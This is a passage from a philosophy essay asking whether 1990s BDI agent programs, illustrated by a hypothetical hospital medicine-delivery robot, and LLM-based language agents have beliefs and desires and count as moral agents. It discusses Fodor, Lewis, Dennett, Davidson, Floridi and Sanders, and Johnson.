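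The robot meets the first condition if language agents do. The atom `allergic(ben, penicillin)` is true if Ben is allergic to penicillin and false if he isn't, and the goal of delivering penicillin to Ana is either fulfilled or not. The robot meets the second condition more dependably than language agents do. If a clerk deletes the allergy atom, Ben gets the penicillin. A language agent's stored sentences affect what it does only when the software retrieves them, as Tom's confusion about the party showed.

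#### The link from belief and desire to action

The third condition is harder to apply, because commonsense psychology has no official list of generalizations. The most important one is presumably that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want, unless something stops them or matters more to them.

In a BDI program, the link from stored beliefs and goals to the matching action holds by construction. Whenever a goal has an applicable plan, the interpreter starts to carry one out, and there is no step at which it could drop the goal. In a language agent, the LLM's plan usually serves the goal, but nothing in the software guarantees this. Fodor requires only that the generalizations be *largely* true, and people are also forgetful and inconsistent, so a tendency is enough. But the 1990s design links beliefs and goals to action more reliably than the new one does.

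The generalization, however, mentions a belief that the action will get the person what she wants, and the robot has no such belief. The connection between handing over a drug and delivering it exists only in the plan, which the interpreter follows without any record that the plan works. If a programmer had written a plan that responded to delivery orders by driving to the laundry, the robot would drive there and then treat the order as dealt with. It already does something similar for Ben, whose order it treats as finished once the message has gone out. The interpreter guarantees that goals and facts will select plans, but this resembles acting on beliefs and desires only as long as the programmers wrote sensible plans.

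A defender of the robot's beliefs could answer that the plan is the missing belief, in the form of an instruction. People know how to tie their shoes without any explicit belief about why the method works. That reply seems reasonable, but it means the program matches ordinary psychology less closely than the word "belief" in the manual suggests. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to match an LLM's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile unless behaviour backs them up. The same caution applies to a data structure called a "belief".

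#### How much of ordinary psychology the program covers

Ordinary psychology includes far more than the link from belief and desire to action. *Folk psychology and Alexa* (2018) quotes Paul Churchland, who names fourteen of its concepts, among them pain, love, fear, suspicion, anger and sympathy. The robot has states that correspond to belief, desire and intention, and perhaps to memory and recognition. Its lack of fear may not matter, because Fodor's condition concerns only belief and desire.

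But the robot also breaks generalizations about belief and desire themselves. People who believe one thing usually believe its more obvious consequences. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, and a nurse who knew that Ben was allergic to penicillin would not give him amoxicillin. Given the order `deliver(amoxicillin, ben)`, the robot looks for an atom `allergic(ben, amoxicillin)`, finds none, and delivers the drug. A programmer could add a rule for this pair of drugs, and more rules for any other pairs she thinks of.

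Desires have a similar problem. People want some things more than others, and they acquire new desires all the time. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains that a goal in symbolic AI, the tradition BDI programs belong to, usually represents a state of the world that the system either achieves or doesn't. It adds that researchers have not agreed on how such a system could give itself new goals.

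Designers can extend the coverage somewhat. Lilobot, the program that plays a child, has five desires, which can be active or inactive, and 17 beliefs about the conversation, the helpline, the people around the child and the child itself. Each belief has a strength between 0 and 1. When the trainee counsellor types something, a language component classifies the message, and fixed rules determine how much each belief or desire changes. Lilobot is closer to a person than the robot is, since it can become more or less convinced of something during a conversation, but the child's whole mind still consists of these 22 beliefs and desires and a table of adjustments.

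Whether BDI programs meet Fodor's third condition therefore depends on how one reads it. On a narrow reading, the generalizations that apply to a system's states have to be mostly true, and the robot passes. On a broad reading, the system has to do most of what people ordinarily expect of something with beliefs and desires, and the robot clearly fails. Someone who wants the argument to cover language agents but not BDI programs has good reason to choose the broad reading, because language agents do much more of what people expect. They draw conclusions from their records, change their plans after hearing news and give reasons when asked.

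#### Bradley's argument from behaviour

The broad reading may exclude language agents too. In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, Bradley (2025) argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have the mental states that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to them. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an AI vendor's summary of the paper, he finds their case too brief to show that the Smallville agents meet Fodor's third condition, though the summary is weaker evidence of his view than the paper itself.

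His example is John Lin, the pharmacist. John's dialogue is stilted, and his married life is so sketchy that his behaviour does not fully support the claim that he believes he is married. A simpler explanation is that John is a fictional character. The summary also reports a doubt about treating the simulated town as a real place in its own right, since some things in it, such as a party, may exist only if the participants have minds. Bradley's separate objection to the architecture compares the LLM to a huge lookup table.

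The weight the behavioural argument deserves depends partly on the LLM, since a better one than Smallville's would write less stilted dialogue and a more convincing marriage. The fictional-character explanation does not weaken in the same way, because a better LLM would also write more lifelike characters. The explanation fits Lilobot at least as well, since Lilobot's designers set out to create a character. On this point, the two kinds of system may be more alike than their difference in fluency suggests.

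### Lewis's functional roles

David Lewis begins with the platitudes of folk psychology, the things that everybody takes for granted about how mental states are connected to one another, to perception and to action. Join all the platitudes into one long statement T, then replace the words "belief", "desire" and "intention" with variables:

∃x ∃y ∃z T(x, y, z)

This formula, a simple example of what philosophers call a Ramsey sentence, is true if there are three kinds of state that stand in the relations the platitudes describe. Those states are beliefs, desires and intentions, whatever they are made of.

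Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this theory almost directly implies that language agents have beliefs and desires, because the stored sentences are there to function as the platitudes describe. That argument works at least as well for BDI programs, whose design goes back to Bratman's account of human planning. Suppose T contains just three platitudes: believers normally come to believe what they perceive, act on their beliefs to get what they want, and stick to an adopted plan until it is finished or fails. The robot's belief base, goal events and intention stacks make the formula true, or nearly true.

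The weak step is the short list of platitudes. Ordinary people also take it for granted that believers notice contradictions, worry about what they want, change their minds for reasons and talk about all of this. If T included those platitudes, no states of the robot would make the formula true. A language agent's states might come closer, though Bradley's doubts apply here too. One could choose a list long enough to exclude the robot and short enough to include language agents, but that choice would need a justification beyond giving the desired answer.

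A rival view, psychofunctionalism, takes the roles that define mental states from the scientific study of human cognition rather than from common sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that, on this view, language agents may lack beliefs and desires because their internal workings are so unlike a human's. BDI programs would lack them for the same reason.

### What becomes of the premises

Premise 1 holds up well on Stalnaker's theory, on the narrow reading of Fodor and on a short version of Lewis's list. Those theories also give the robot beliefs and desires, so anyone who finds that result unacceptable will think they attribute beliefs and desires too widely. On Dennett's theory the premise is false as stated. His test is how well interpreting a system as having beliefs predicts its behaviour, and a system can store states of the right kind without passing that test, or pass it without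 storing them. The premise is also false on the broad reading of Fodor and on a long version of Lewis's list, since the robot has stored states that track the world, set ends and cause its behaviour, but still doesn't qualify as having beliefs and desires.

Rejecting the simple form of premise 1 would not refute the claim that language agents have beliefs and desires, but it would make premise 2 harder to defend. Under the simple form, one can establish premise 2 by opening a file and finding the sentences. If the standard includes wide conformity to ordinary psychology, or behaviour best explained by goals, premise 2 becomes a claim about how language agents behave over time. Bradley doubts that claim, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave a closely related question open.

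The four theories give no reason to reject premise 3, that whatever acts on its beliefs and desires is an agent. But being an agent means less when less is required to have a belief. If the robot has beliefs and desires, it is an agent, though perhaps in a sense fairly close to the loose one programmers already use, and many people could accept that.

They would find it much harder to accept what premise 4 adds, because delivering penicillin is a morally weighty job. If a clerk forgot to record Ana's allergy and the robot gave her the drug, the robot would either have done wrong or need an excuse. Defenders of undemanding theories seem aware that the states in question are slight. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* reviews the main theories of desire much as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do and concludes that realistic AI systems can have desires, but adds that this gives them minds only "in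 a minimal sense". According to the vendor's summary, Bradley largely sets such theories aside because they make it almost trivially easy for an AI system to have mental states, and he questions whether states that are so easy to have could be a basis for wellbeing. Such states look no better as a basis for moral agency, so anyone who relies on an undemanding theory for premise 1 needs a much better defence of premise 4.

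## What was said about the moral status of the older programs

A defender of premise 4 could accept that the medicine-delivery robot is a minimal moral agent and say that people in the 1990s failed to notice this. Whether this is believable depends partly on what people said about such software at the time. Engineers freely described software in mental terms, mostly for practical reasons. A smaller group of philosophers and computer ethicists asked whether software could be a moral agent, and some of them concluded that even quite simple programs could be.

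### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended the use of mental words for machines some years before BDI programs existed. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) considers a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. McCarthy ascribes to it three beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He does not ascribe to it beliefs about anything else, such as the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo.

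McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and says he insists on doing so partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. His serious reasons concern bigger programs. Even someone who has the complete code often can't observe the program's current state, and a simulation may be far too slow to be useful. A fault may also be easier to find if one thinks of it as a false belief. When a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, won't run a user's program, a technician can ask whether the system believes the user has exhausted his quota, and then look for the cause. McCarthy calls all his reasons epistemological, meaning that people need such talk because of limits on what they can find out, and none of them concerns right and wrong.

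He was also careful about how much he ascribed. He writes that we need not say the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language and not to the thermostat's. When a stuck valve overheated the upper floor of his own house, he saw no reason to say that the heating system knew it couldn't turn off the hot water. He thought a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would report failures. The robot at the shut fire door does badly by that standard.

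The philosopher John Searle made fun of the idea that the thermostat has beliefs. In a passage that appears in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what the thermostat believed, lists the three beliefs McCarthy gave, and says that he admires McCarthy's courage. The joke works only on readers who already find the idea absurd, so it is more evidence of a common reaction than an argument. (Searle's actual argument, the Chinese room, is about whether programs understand the symbols they handle.) The joke is also less funny when applied to BDI programs, because the robot's programmer typed a list of beliefs into its code, whereas McCarthy chose the thermostat's beliefs himself and did not assume that the machine stored any sentences.

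### Weak and strong agents

McCarthy was describing machines that people had mostly built without thinking about beliefs. Yoav Shoham's paper "Agent Oriented Programming" (1993) proposed writing programs in mental terms from the start, so that the programmer specifies an agent's beliefs and commitments. The field was open about its debt to philosophy. Espinasse's course notes, *Modèles d'agents* (2021), for example, list Shoham's paper together with Dennett's *The Intentional Stance*.

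Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, distinguished a weak and a strong sense of "agent" in researchers' use of the word. The weak sense is close to the loose computing use, except that an agent must also communicate with other agents and take the initiative in pursuing goals. They suggest picturing such an agent as a kind of "UNIX-like software process", which nobody thinks of as capable of wrongdoing. In the strong sense, designers also conceive or build the system using concepts that people usually apply to one another. In lecture slides also called *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge gives belief, desire, obligation and choice as examples.

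Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, explains that the strong sense requires the program to represent these concepts explicitly. Checking this means looking inside the program, while the weak sense depends only on what an outside observer can see. The strong sense is very close to premise 1, and BDI programs satisfy it by design. Engineers thus already had a category for systems whose stored beliefs and goals cause their behaviour. They used it to build software, and apparently did not think that belonging to it made a program answerable for anything, even though "obligation" was one of the concepts on the list.

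They were not all speaking loosely. Wooldridge calls the weak notion a useful computational metaphor, but McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), finds that AI researchers generally assume that their systems act and rarely defend the claim. Sceptics compare such talk to saying that a volcano destroyed a village, which does not imply that the volcano is an agent. Wong also notes that researchers have been much more cautious about whether AI systems understand anything, perhaps because Searle's argument forced them to think about understanding, whereas no equally famous argument made them think about agency.

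### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, accepted that software much simpler than OASIS can be a moral agent, a conclusion the objection treats as absurd. Their paper is widely cited, with 716 citing publications in the Scopus database, and Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, credit them with drawing attention to the moral status of computer systems.

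Floridi and Sanders use three criteria for agency.

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

In a 2014 chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi requires little beyond agency for moral agency. An agent is a moral agent if it can perform an action that can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states. Porter's account of LLMs builds on this work but requires more.

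Whether a system meets the criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to take into account. Floridi illustrates this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie made out of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position the machine could face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves, and the operator draws a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game, and after a win adds more of the same colours. To someone who sees only the results of many games, Menace changes how it chooses moves with experience, so at this level it is an agent. Someone who also sees the boxes and the operating instructions can see that the rules are fixed and only the numbers of beads change, so at that level Menace is not adaptable and therefore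 not an agent.

### The three tests applied to the robot

The medicine-delivery robot is clearly interactive, since an order from the pharmacy changes its stored goals and a camera report changes its belief base.

The program is also autonomous in the required sense. With the extra plan for shut doors, it waits a minute and then adopts the goal again unprompted. Even without that plan, it moves from one step of a delivery to the next by its own internal transitions. Floridi denies autonomy to a hospital thermostat that reads patients' data and regulates the heating, but only because it has no such transitions.

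Whether the robot is adaptable depends on the observer. Suppose a nurse reports an allergy by tapping Ana's room number and "penicillin" on the robot's screen, and the screen software adds `allergic(ana, penicillin)` to the belief base. From then on, the program responds to orders of penicillin for Ana by messaging the pharmacist. A patient watching from the corridor sees an interaction change the rule that connects orders to deliveries. A programmer sees one more stored fact and the same two plans. The robot is therefore an agent, and a moral agent, from the patient's point of view but not from the programmer's.

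A language agent gets the same verdict for the same reason. A conversation seems to change how the agent responds to things if an observer can't look inside, but an observer who can read the text files and knows that the network stays fixed while the agent works can see that only the stored text has changed. The three criteria therefore don't support counting language agents as moral agents while excluding BDI programs. They also give no special role to beliefs and desires, so Floridi and Sanders could accept the argument's conclusion without relying on its first three premises.

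It is odd for a program to stop being a moral agent when someone reads its code. Floridi answers that observers can compare and rank levels of abstraction, and that a level that hides the code is appropriate for modern software because its users can't see the code. This is a reasonable choice for describing what users deal with. It is less clear why their ignorance should decide whether the robot can do wrong, especially as a hospital investigating a death would want to read the code. The criterion may also be too strict. If scientists could one day describe a person's brain as states that change according to fixed laws, the person would not be adaptable at that level either. Floridi leaves open whether such a description is possible.

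#### Good and bad robots

Floridi and Sanders also say how to tell a good artificial agent from a bad one. People choose a threshold function f of the features they observe, and a tolerance τ. The agent is morally good if, at all times t,

f(x₁(t), …, xₙ(t)) ≤ τ

Floridi suggests that f for an email filter could be the percentage of messages it wrongly blocks or lets through. For the robot, f could be the number of patients who have received a drug they are allergic to, with τ set at 0. If a clerk forgets to record Ana's penicillin allergy and the robot gives her penicillin, the robot is bad. If f instead counts only deliveries that contradict the records, the same robot is good. People set the standard in both cases, and the program has no access to it. Calling the robot bad seems to mean only that it did not meet a specification, which is also true of a faulty kettle.

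Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an effect if it is the source of the effect and the effect is morally good or evil. It is responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it also has the right intentional states. Floridi concedes that it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app. He compares artificial agents with search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although the search is a game to them; with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother despite trying not to; and with young children, whose parents judge their actions before they are old enough to be responsible.

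The three comparisons support different points. Oedipus understands what he has done, and blinds himself over it. A young child doesn't yet understand, but her parents tell her that pinching hurts so that she will learn. Only the dog is much like the robot, and it is also the one people would be most reluctant to call a moral agent.

### The designer's intentions

The philosopher Deborah Johnson rejects this approach. *Computer systems* (Johnson, 2006) sets out what theories of action usually require for behaviour to count as an action that people can judge morally.

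1. There is an agent with internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, which include an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on someone or something that the behaviour can help or harm.

Johnson grants that computer systems meet every condition except the one about mental states. She denies that their internal states are mental, and adds that even if they were, computers would still lack an intending to act, which comes from the agent's freedom. For example, John and Jack may have exactly the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but John shoots her and Jack doesn't, because only John forms the intending to act.

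BDI programs have a data structure called an intention, but it would not satisfy Johnson. Two copies of the robot's program with the same beliefs, goal and plans will start the same plan in the same circumstances, whereas two copies of a language agent may well behave differently, because LLMs normally choose words partly at random. Johnson anticipates this sort of reply. She says that some computer systems may be non-deterministic, but that we cannot know whether they are so in the way that matters morally in people.

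Johnson thinks every computer system carries the intentions of the people who made it. A landmine may kill a child years after a war, far from its designer and the soldiers who laid it, but it explodes there because of what they did. She thinks the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better ways of breaking in. It learns only as its designers programmed it to learn. If they can't foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk and should be careful. Designer, system and user act together, and moral evaluation should cover all three. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* contains a similar argument, that robots, as products of engineering, can't have the kind of autonomy responsibility requires.

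This fits the robot well. After Ana's injury, one would ask the programmer why a missing record counts as the absence of an allergy, the clerk why the record was missing, and the hospital why it relied on both.

Johnson's stronger claim, that computer systems can never be moral agents, needs more support than she gives it. She calls human freedom somewhat mysterious and says we can't know whether a computer's non-determinism resembles it, which is a reason to leave the question open. Being made by people doesn't settle the matter either, since parents also bring children into existence and train them, often with great care. If she is right, neither language agents nor BDI programs are moral agents. The argument about language agents then fails because computers lack freedom, and the comparison with BDI programs is unnecessary.

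### What the silence proves

Floridi and Sanders show that the objection can't simply appeal to universal agreement. It remains true that few people, if any, made the claim about BDI programs in particular, and the question is how much this silence counts for. If M is the claim that some BDI programs are minimal moral agents, then by Bayes' rule

odds of M after the silence = odds of M before × P(silence | M) / P(silence | not M)

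The silence is strong evidence against M only if people would probably have spoken up had M been true. Suppose, for illustration, that the silence was 90% likely if M is true and 98% likely if M is false. Someone who initially gave M a 50% probability should then lower it only to about 48%.

How near the ratio is to 1 depends on why people were silent. Perhaps the programs were so plainly not moral agents that nobody thought it needed saying. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) offer some support for this in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, where they say that most philosophers saw no serious connection between the agents they studied and those of computer science until LLMs arrived. For philosophers, an agent is something that things can be up to. A cat can decide whether to scratch the couch, but whether and how a Mars rover explores is up to people. On this account, the silence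 reflects a judgement about artificial systems in general, and its force comes from the reason behind it, not from how many people held it.

It is also possible that nobody asked about the moral status of the older programs, though people did ask about machines in general. Peter Danielson published *Artificial Morality* in 1992, James Gips wrote "Towards the Ethical Robot" in 1995, and Dennett asked in 1997 who is to blame when HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills. Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, describe computer ethicists as intrigued by what computers might develop into. That interest in the future probably helps explain why the older programs got so little attention. As Johnson also observes, all sides agreed that existing computers were primitive, so they argued mostly about later ones. They were less interested in a working program that sequenced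 aircraft over Sydney than in HAL, and the people who built that program were writing for other engineers. Some researchers later built BDI programs with explicit ethical rules, but they were asking how to make software behave well.

Engineers' use of mental words as shorthand would also explain why nobody drew a moral conclusion about these programs. A technician who says the system "believes" a quota is exhausted is looking for a bug, and the question of blame never comes up. But this explanation gives no reason to think the moral conclusion would have been false.

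Finally, people may be biased against machines. Wong notes that we have always been readier to see agency in the animals closest to us than in more distant creatures. A BDI program stores `room(ana, 12)`, which doesn't look like anything a person would say, while a language agent writes fluent English. The same bias could therefore have led people to overlook the older programs and be too generous to the new ones. Anyone who explains the silence about the older programs this way should also distrust the impression that language agents are different.

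The main reason for the silence is probably that nobody asked whether BDI programs were moral agents, and the shorthand is a close second. Both would have produced silence whether or not the programs were moral agents, so the silence proves very little. The objection needs a direct reason to deny that the robot is a moral agent, such as something it can't do or understand.

### What accepting the result costs

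If silence about the moral status of BDI programs is only weak evidence that they weren't moral agents, a defender of the argument can consistently say that they were minimal moral agents too. How hard that is to accept depends on what people use the term "moral agent" for.

Blame is the easiest case, because Floridi and Sanders do not think artificial agents can deserve it. On their view, one can say that the robot harmed Ana but not that it deserves blame. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* goes further, arguing that praise and censure make sense only for conscious beings.

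Floridi's account keeps correction only in name. He matches the ways people punish one another with ways of dealing with software: monitoring and modifying a program, disconnecting it from the network, and deleting it without a backup. He remarks that antivirus programs already do much the same to infected files. But engineers repair, isolate and scrap faulty machines of every kind without first asking whether a machine is a moral agent. If the answer makes no difference to what they do, the term "moral agent" isn't guiding them.

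Floridi's best case concerns how software is designed. Large teams write it, managers shape it, programmers reuse components of uncertain origin, and the result may adapt after release. When the software does harm, there may be no clearly accountable individual, and treating the program itself as accountable at least gives investigators something definite to examine. He also thinks most of the professional code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, would make sense as part of a program's specification.

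These benefits don't require calling the program a moral agent. Brey (2014) proposes calling such artefacts "moral factors", things that affect what is right or what happens to people without being moral agents. An investigator can examine the robot's program as a factor in Ana's injury, and a designer can write safety requirements for it, while the people involved keep their responsibility. Johnson worries that the term "moral agent" draws attention away from those people. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the related question of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible, a conclusion that might benefit a company facing a lawsuit.

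Anyone who hoped to say something notable about language agents faces a further problem. If the robot is a minimal moral agent, and so perhaps is an email filter, then it is no great discovery that a language agent is one. It also becomes hard to keep the comparison with small children, which made the idea of a minimal moral agent attractive in the first place. A parent who tells a four-year-old that she has hurt her brother expects it to matter to her, at least eventually. A nurse can tell the robot that it has hurt Ana, but this would have no more effect than the report of Ben's fall. If the nurse told a language agent the same thing, it could store the sentence in its memory and change its plans for the next day.

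## What each kind of system can represent and handle

Since the silence about BDI programs proves so little, anyone who wants to say that the medicine-delivery robot is not a moral agent needs to name something that it lacks and language agents have. Breadth is the obvious candidate. The robot's program is about rooms, drugs and allergies, whereas a language agent can take in a sentence about almost anything. Shevlin relied on the same difference to separate LLMs from chess computers. But "breadth" covers at least four abilities, and a system can have one without the others:

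- recombining known concepts, so that a system that can represent Ana in room 12 and Ben in room 14 can also represent Ana in room 14
- an open vocabulary, which includes things no designer supplied a word for
- free use of beliefs, so that any belief can affect any decision it turns out to be relevant to
- forming new goals that nobody put on a list

### Recombining known concepts

Philosophers have a well-known test for recombination, the Generality Constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, quote his statement of it. Roughly, someone who can think that a is F must have the conceptual resources to think that a is G, for every property G that he has a conception of. Evans meant the same to hold for the subject of the thought. Each thought lies where two series cross:

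a is F, b is F, c is F, …

a is F, a is G, a is H, …

Anyone who can think that Ana is tired and that Ben is hungry, for example, must also be able to think that Ana is hungry.

The robot's program starts with two predicates, `room` and `allergic`, and five constants: `ana`, `ben`, `penicillin`, `12` and `14`. With two patients, two rooms and one drug, there are four possible atoms about rooms and two about allergies. The program starts with three of these six, but it could store any of the others and act on them correctly. Given `room(ana, 14)`, the robot would take Ana's penicillin to room 14, and given `allergic(ana, penicillin)`, it would message the pharmacist. Jason also lets any constant fill any place, which makes 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 atoms, including `room(penicillin, ana)`. To exclude such combinations, Evans added a proviso that the predicate must suit the kind of subject. In Clapp and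 Duhau's example, someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime.

Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point about what they call systematicity. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might understand one without the other, because they could learn any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that sentences and thoughts both have parts that can be rearranged. They think no mind consists of unrelated thoughts, and they expect the same of animals. If you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, they would bet that you can also teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

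BDI programs are systematic by construction, since an interpreter that can store `visits(ana, ben)` can also store `visits(ben, ana)`. They can build an unlimited number of expressions from a few parts, because atoms can contain nested structure, such as `room(neighbour(ana), 12)` and `room(neighbour(neighbour(ana)), 14)`. Fodor and Pylyshyn were defending systems that store structured symbols against the neural networks of their day, which they thought did not guarantee systematicity. An LLM is a neural network, and although it easily handles both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", their test favours BDI programs if it favours either design.

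Neither test depends on how many things a system can think about. Evans's constraint applies only to concepts the thinker already has, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say that systematicity concerns syntax, not vocabulary. For example, someone can know the word "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is.

A defender of the argument for language agents might object that storing `room(ana, 14)` is not the same as thinking it. Clapp and Duhau point out that the constraint is a family of principles, which differ over what sort of ability is required, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many recombinations a thinker must manage. For Evans, entertaining a thought involves knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. The robot presumably doesn't know that, but this would be a failure of understanding rather than breadth. Demanding versions may also exclude people, and Evans himself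 allowed that the constraint may be an ideal our thoughts only approximate. *The Generality of Particular Thought*, whose abstract rejects his strong version, argues for a weaker one. Versions that are easier for people to meet are also easier for the robot to meet.

### An event nobody planned for

The other three abilities are easier to see in Ben's fall. The camera software sends `on_floor(ben)`, no plan matches it, and the robot goes on with its round. The program can store this fact because its belief base accepts any well-formed atom, including `smoke(corridor)` or `crying(ben)`. Its vocabulary is unlimited only in that sense. A new atom changes what the robot does only if some plan or rule contains the same symbol, and the programmers wrote all the plans and rules.

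Suppose the belief base also contains `given(ben, amoxicillin)`, because a nurse gave Ben a capsule ten minutes before he fell and the hospital's computer passed on the record. A doctor who saw the three facts together would suspect a severe allergic reaction. The robot has all three but does nothing with them, because each plan's context determines in advance which beliefs matter to which event, and nobody wrote a plan that connects an allergy, a capsule and a fall.

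The robot also cannot decide to help. Its goals come from the original program, from messages, and from subgoals in the bodies of its plans, and none of these contains a goal of getting help for Ben.

A language agent could control the same robot, with the same camera and motors, and be able to send the pharmacist any text. If its memory works like Smallville's, the software writes a sentence saying that Ben is lying on the floor of room 14, then scores the stored records for recency, importance and relevance. The capsule is recent and the allergy concerns Ben, so both records will probably score well. The software sends them to the LLM with the new sentence and prompts it to decide whether the robot should react. The LLM would very likely reply that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin and that Ben may be having an allergic reaction. It could then write a new plan in which the robot messages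 the pharmacist to send emergency help to room 14, waits there, and delivers Ana's medicine afterwards. Nobody had listed a fall as a reason to message the pharmacist or given the agent the goal of getting help for Ben.

This success depends on retrieval. If the software fails to retrieve the allergy record, as it did with one of Tom's records about the party, the LLM may treat the incident as an ordinary fall. The agent can freely use the beliefs that reach the LLM's context window, but these may be only a small part of what it has stored.

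BDI programmers can write more plans. One line would make the robot call a nurse whenever someone is on the floor, and a few more would cover allergic reactions. They would then need plans for smoke, a flooded bathroom, and a patient trying to climb out of a window. Bădică and colleagues describe the same difficulty with expert systems, an earlier kind of program that applied rules engineers had gathered from specialists. One of these systems, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections at least as well as human experts. But expert systems failed on anything outside their rules, and gathering the rules by hand took so much work that it limited their use. A catch-all plan that reports every unexpected event to a nurse would not help much, because the program can't tell which events matter. The nurse would hear about Ben's fall, along with every shut door and every visitor.

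Bădică and colleagues explain that an older agent picks a ready-made plan that calls a known operation, while a language agent uses descriptions of its tools to work out which one it needs and composes the call on the spot. This flexibility helps in new situations but makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict and verify. The LLM might wrongly conclude that Ben is doing his exercises, or invent a medical history for him. A system that can write itself new goals can also drift from the ones it was given.

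### A thermostat with eyes and ears

So the robot handles much less than a language agent does. A defender still has to show that this bears on whether a system has beliefs. Dennett gives one reason to think it does in *True Believers*. He supposes for the sake of argument that a thermostat has about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then takes most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate a water tank, so all we can say is that it believes some A is too F, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K.

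Dennett then gives the device an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also now chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm, and so reduces the number of ways to interpret its internal states. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though never in principle. At that point, Dennett says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

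The improvements connect the device to its surroundings in more ways, and they also allow each internal state to be inferred from more states and used as a premise in more reasoning. The robot has few connections of either kind. Its atom about Ben's allergy usually comes from a clerk's keyboard and is used only to choose between two plans. Because these connections are so limited, the same program could carry spare parts around a factory.

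In a language agent, the sentence "Ben is allergic to penicillin" can affect any number of things, including which drugs the agent withholds, how it interprets a rash, what it tells Ben's daughter and what it suspects when he falls. Anyone who read the sentence as being about a machine would have to reinterpret all of this behaviour too, which would be very hard. But a language agent that only receives and sends text has a single, narrow connection to its surroundings. If someone had replaced Smallville with a quite different simulation that sent the same sentences, the characters could not have noticed. By Dennett's standard, a language agent does well on reasoning but poorly on contact with the world, unless it has cameras and other instruments, as it does in the hospital.

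### A web of beliefs

Davidson's requirement is much stricter than Dennett's. As Roskies explains in *Davidson on Believers*, Davidson argues that anything with propositional attitudes, such as believing, hoping or wanting that something is so, has language. He concludes that animals other than humans have no propositional attitudes, because they don't have language.

The standard example is a story by Norman Malcolm, which Davidson retells in his essay "Rational Animals". A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this and paws at the trunk of the oak. It is natural to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak, but Davidson doubts that it has enough other beliefs for this to be true. To believe something about a tree, one must presumably believe many things about trees in general, such as that they grow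 and have leaves or needles. According to a summary of the essay on Notes from the Wired, a personal website, beliefs, desires and intentions come as a set, so no creature could have just one of them.

BDI programs have states called beliefs, desires and intentions, but they lack the web of related beliefs and concepts. For the atom `allergic(ben, penicillin)` to be a belief about an allergy, the robot should have some idea that allergies are bodily reactions and can kill, and it has none. Kibble's *Communication Breakdown* draws much the same contrast between BDI programs and Davidson's view that holding even one belief requires a substantial body of beliefs and concepts and the ability to draw logical inferences with them. On Davidson's view, only a language user can show that it has these. Kibble finds it unclear whether a BDI program has conceptual knowledge at all.

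A language agent seems to have a large enough web of beliefs to satisfy anyone. It can explain what an allergy is, for example, and then explain histamine. Davidson might still not count it as a believer, because having language in his sense includes expressing one's own thoughts and understanding other people's, and fluent text does not by itself establish either. According to Kibble, Davidson also said that an autonomous drone attacks its target because its designers and operators have certain desires, not because the drone has them, and he declined to say whether computers' origin is all that prevents them from being rational.

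The web of related beliefs may matter more than the number of concepts. The university notes *Donald Davidson* connect the essay with Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects its master to beat it tomorrow. In a few minutes, a programmer could give the robot the atom `due(penicillin, ana, tomorrow)` and a plan that acts on it the next morning. The robot would then represent something that Wittgenstein thought we can't attribute to a dog, but it would still cope with a hospital corridor much less well than a dog would.

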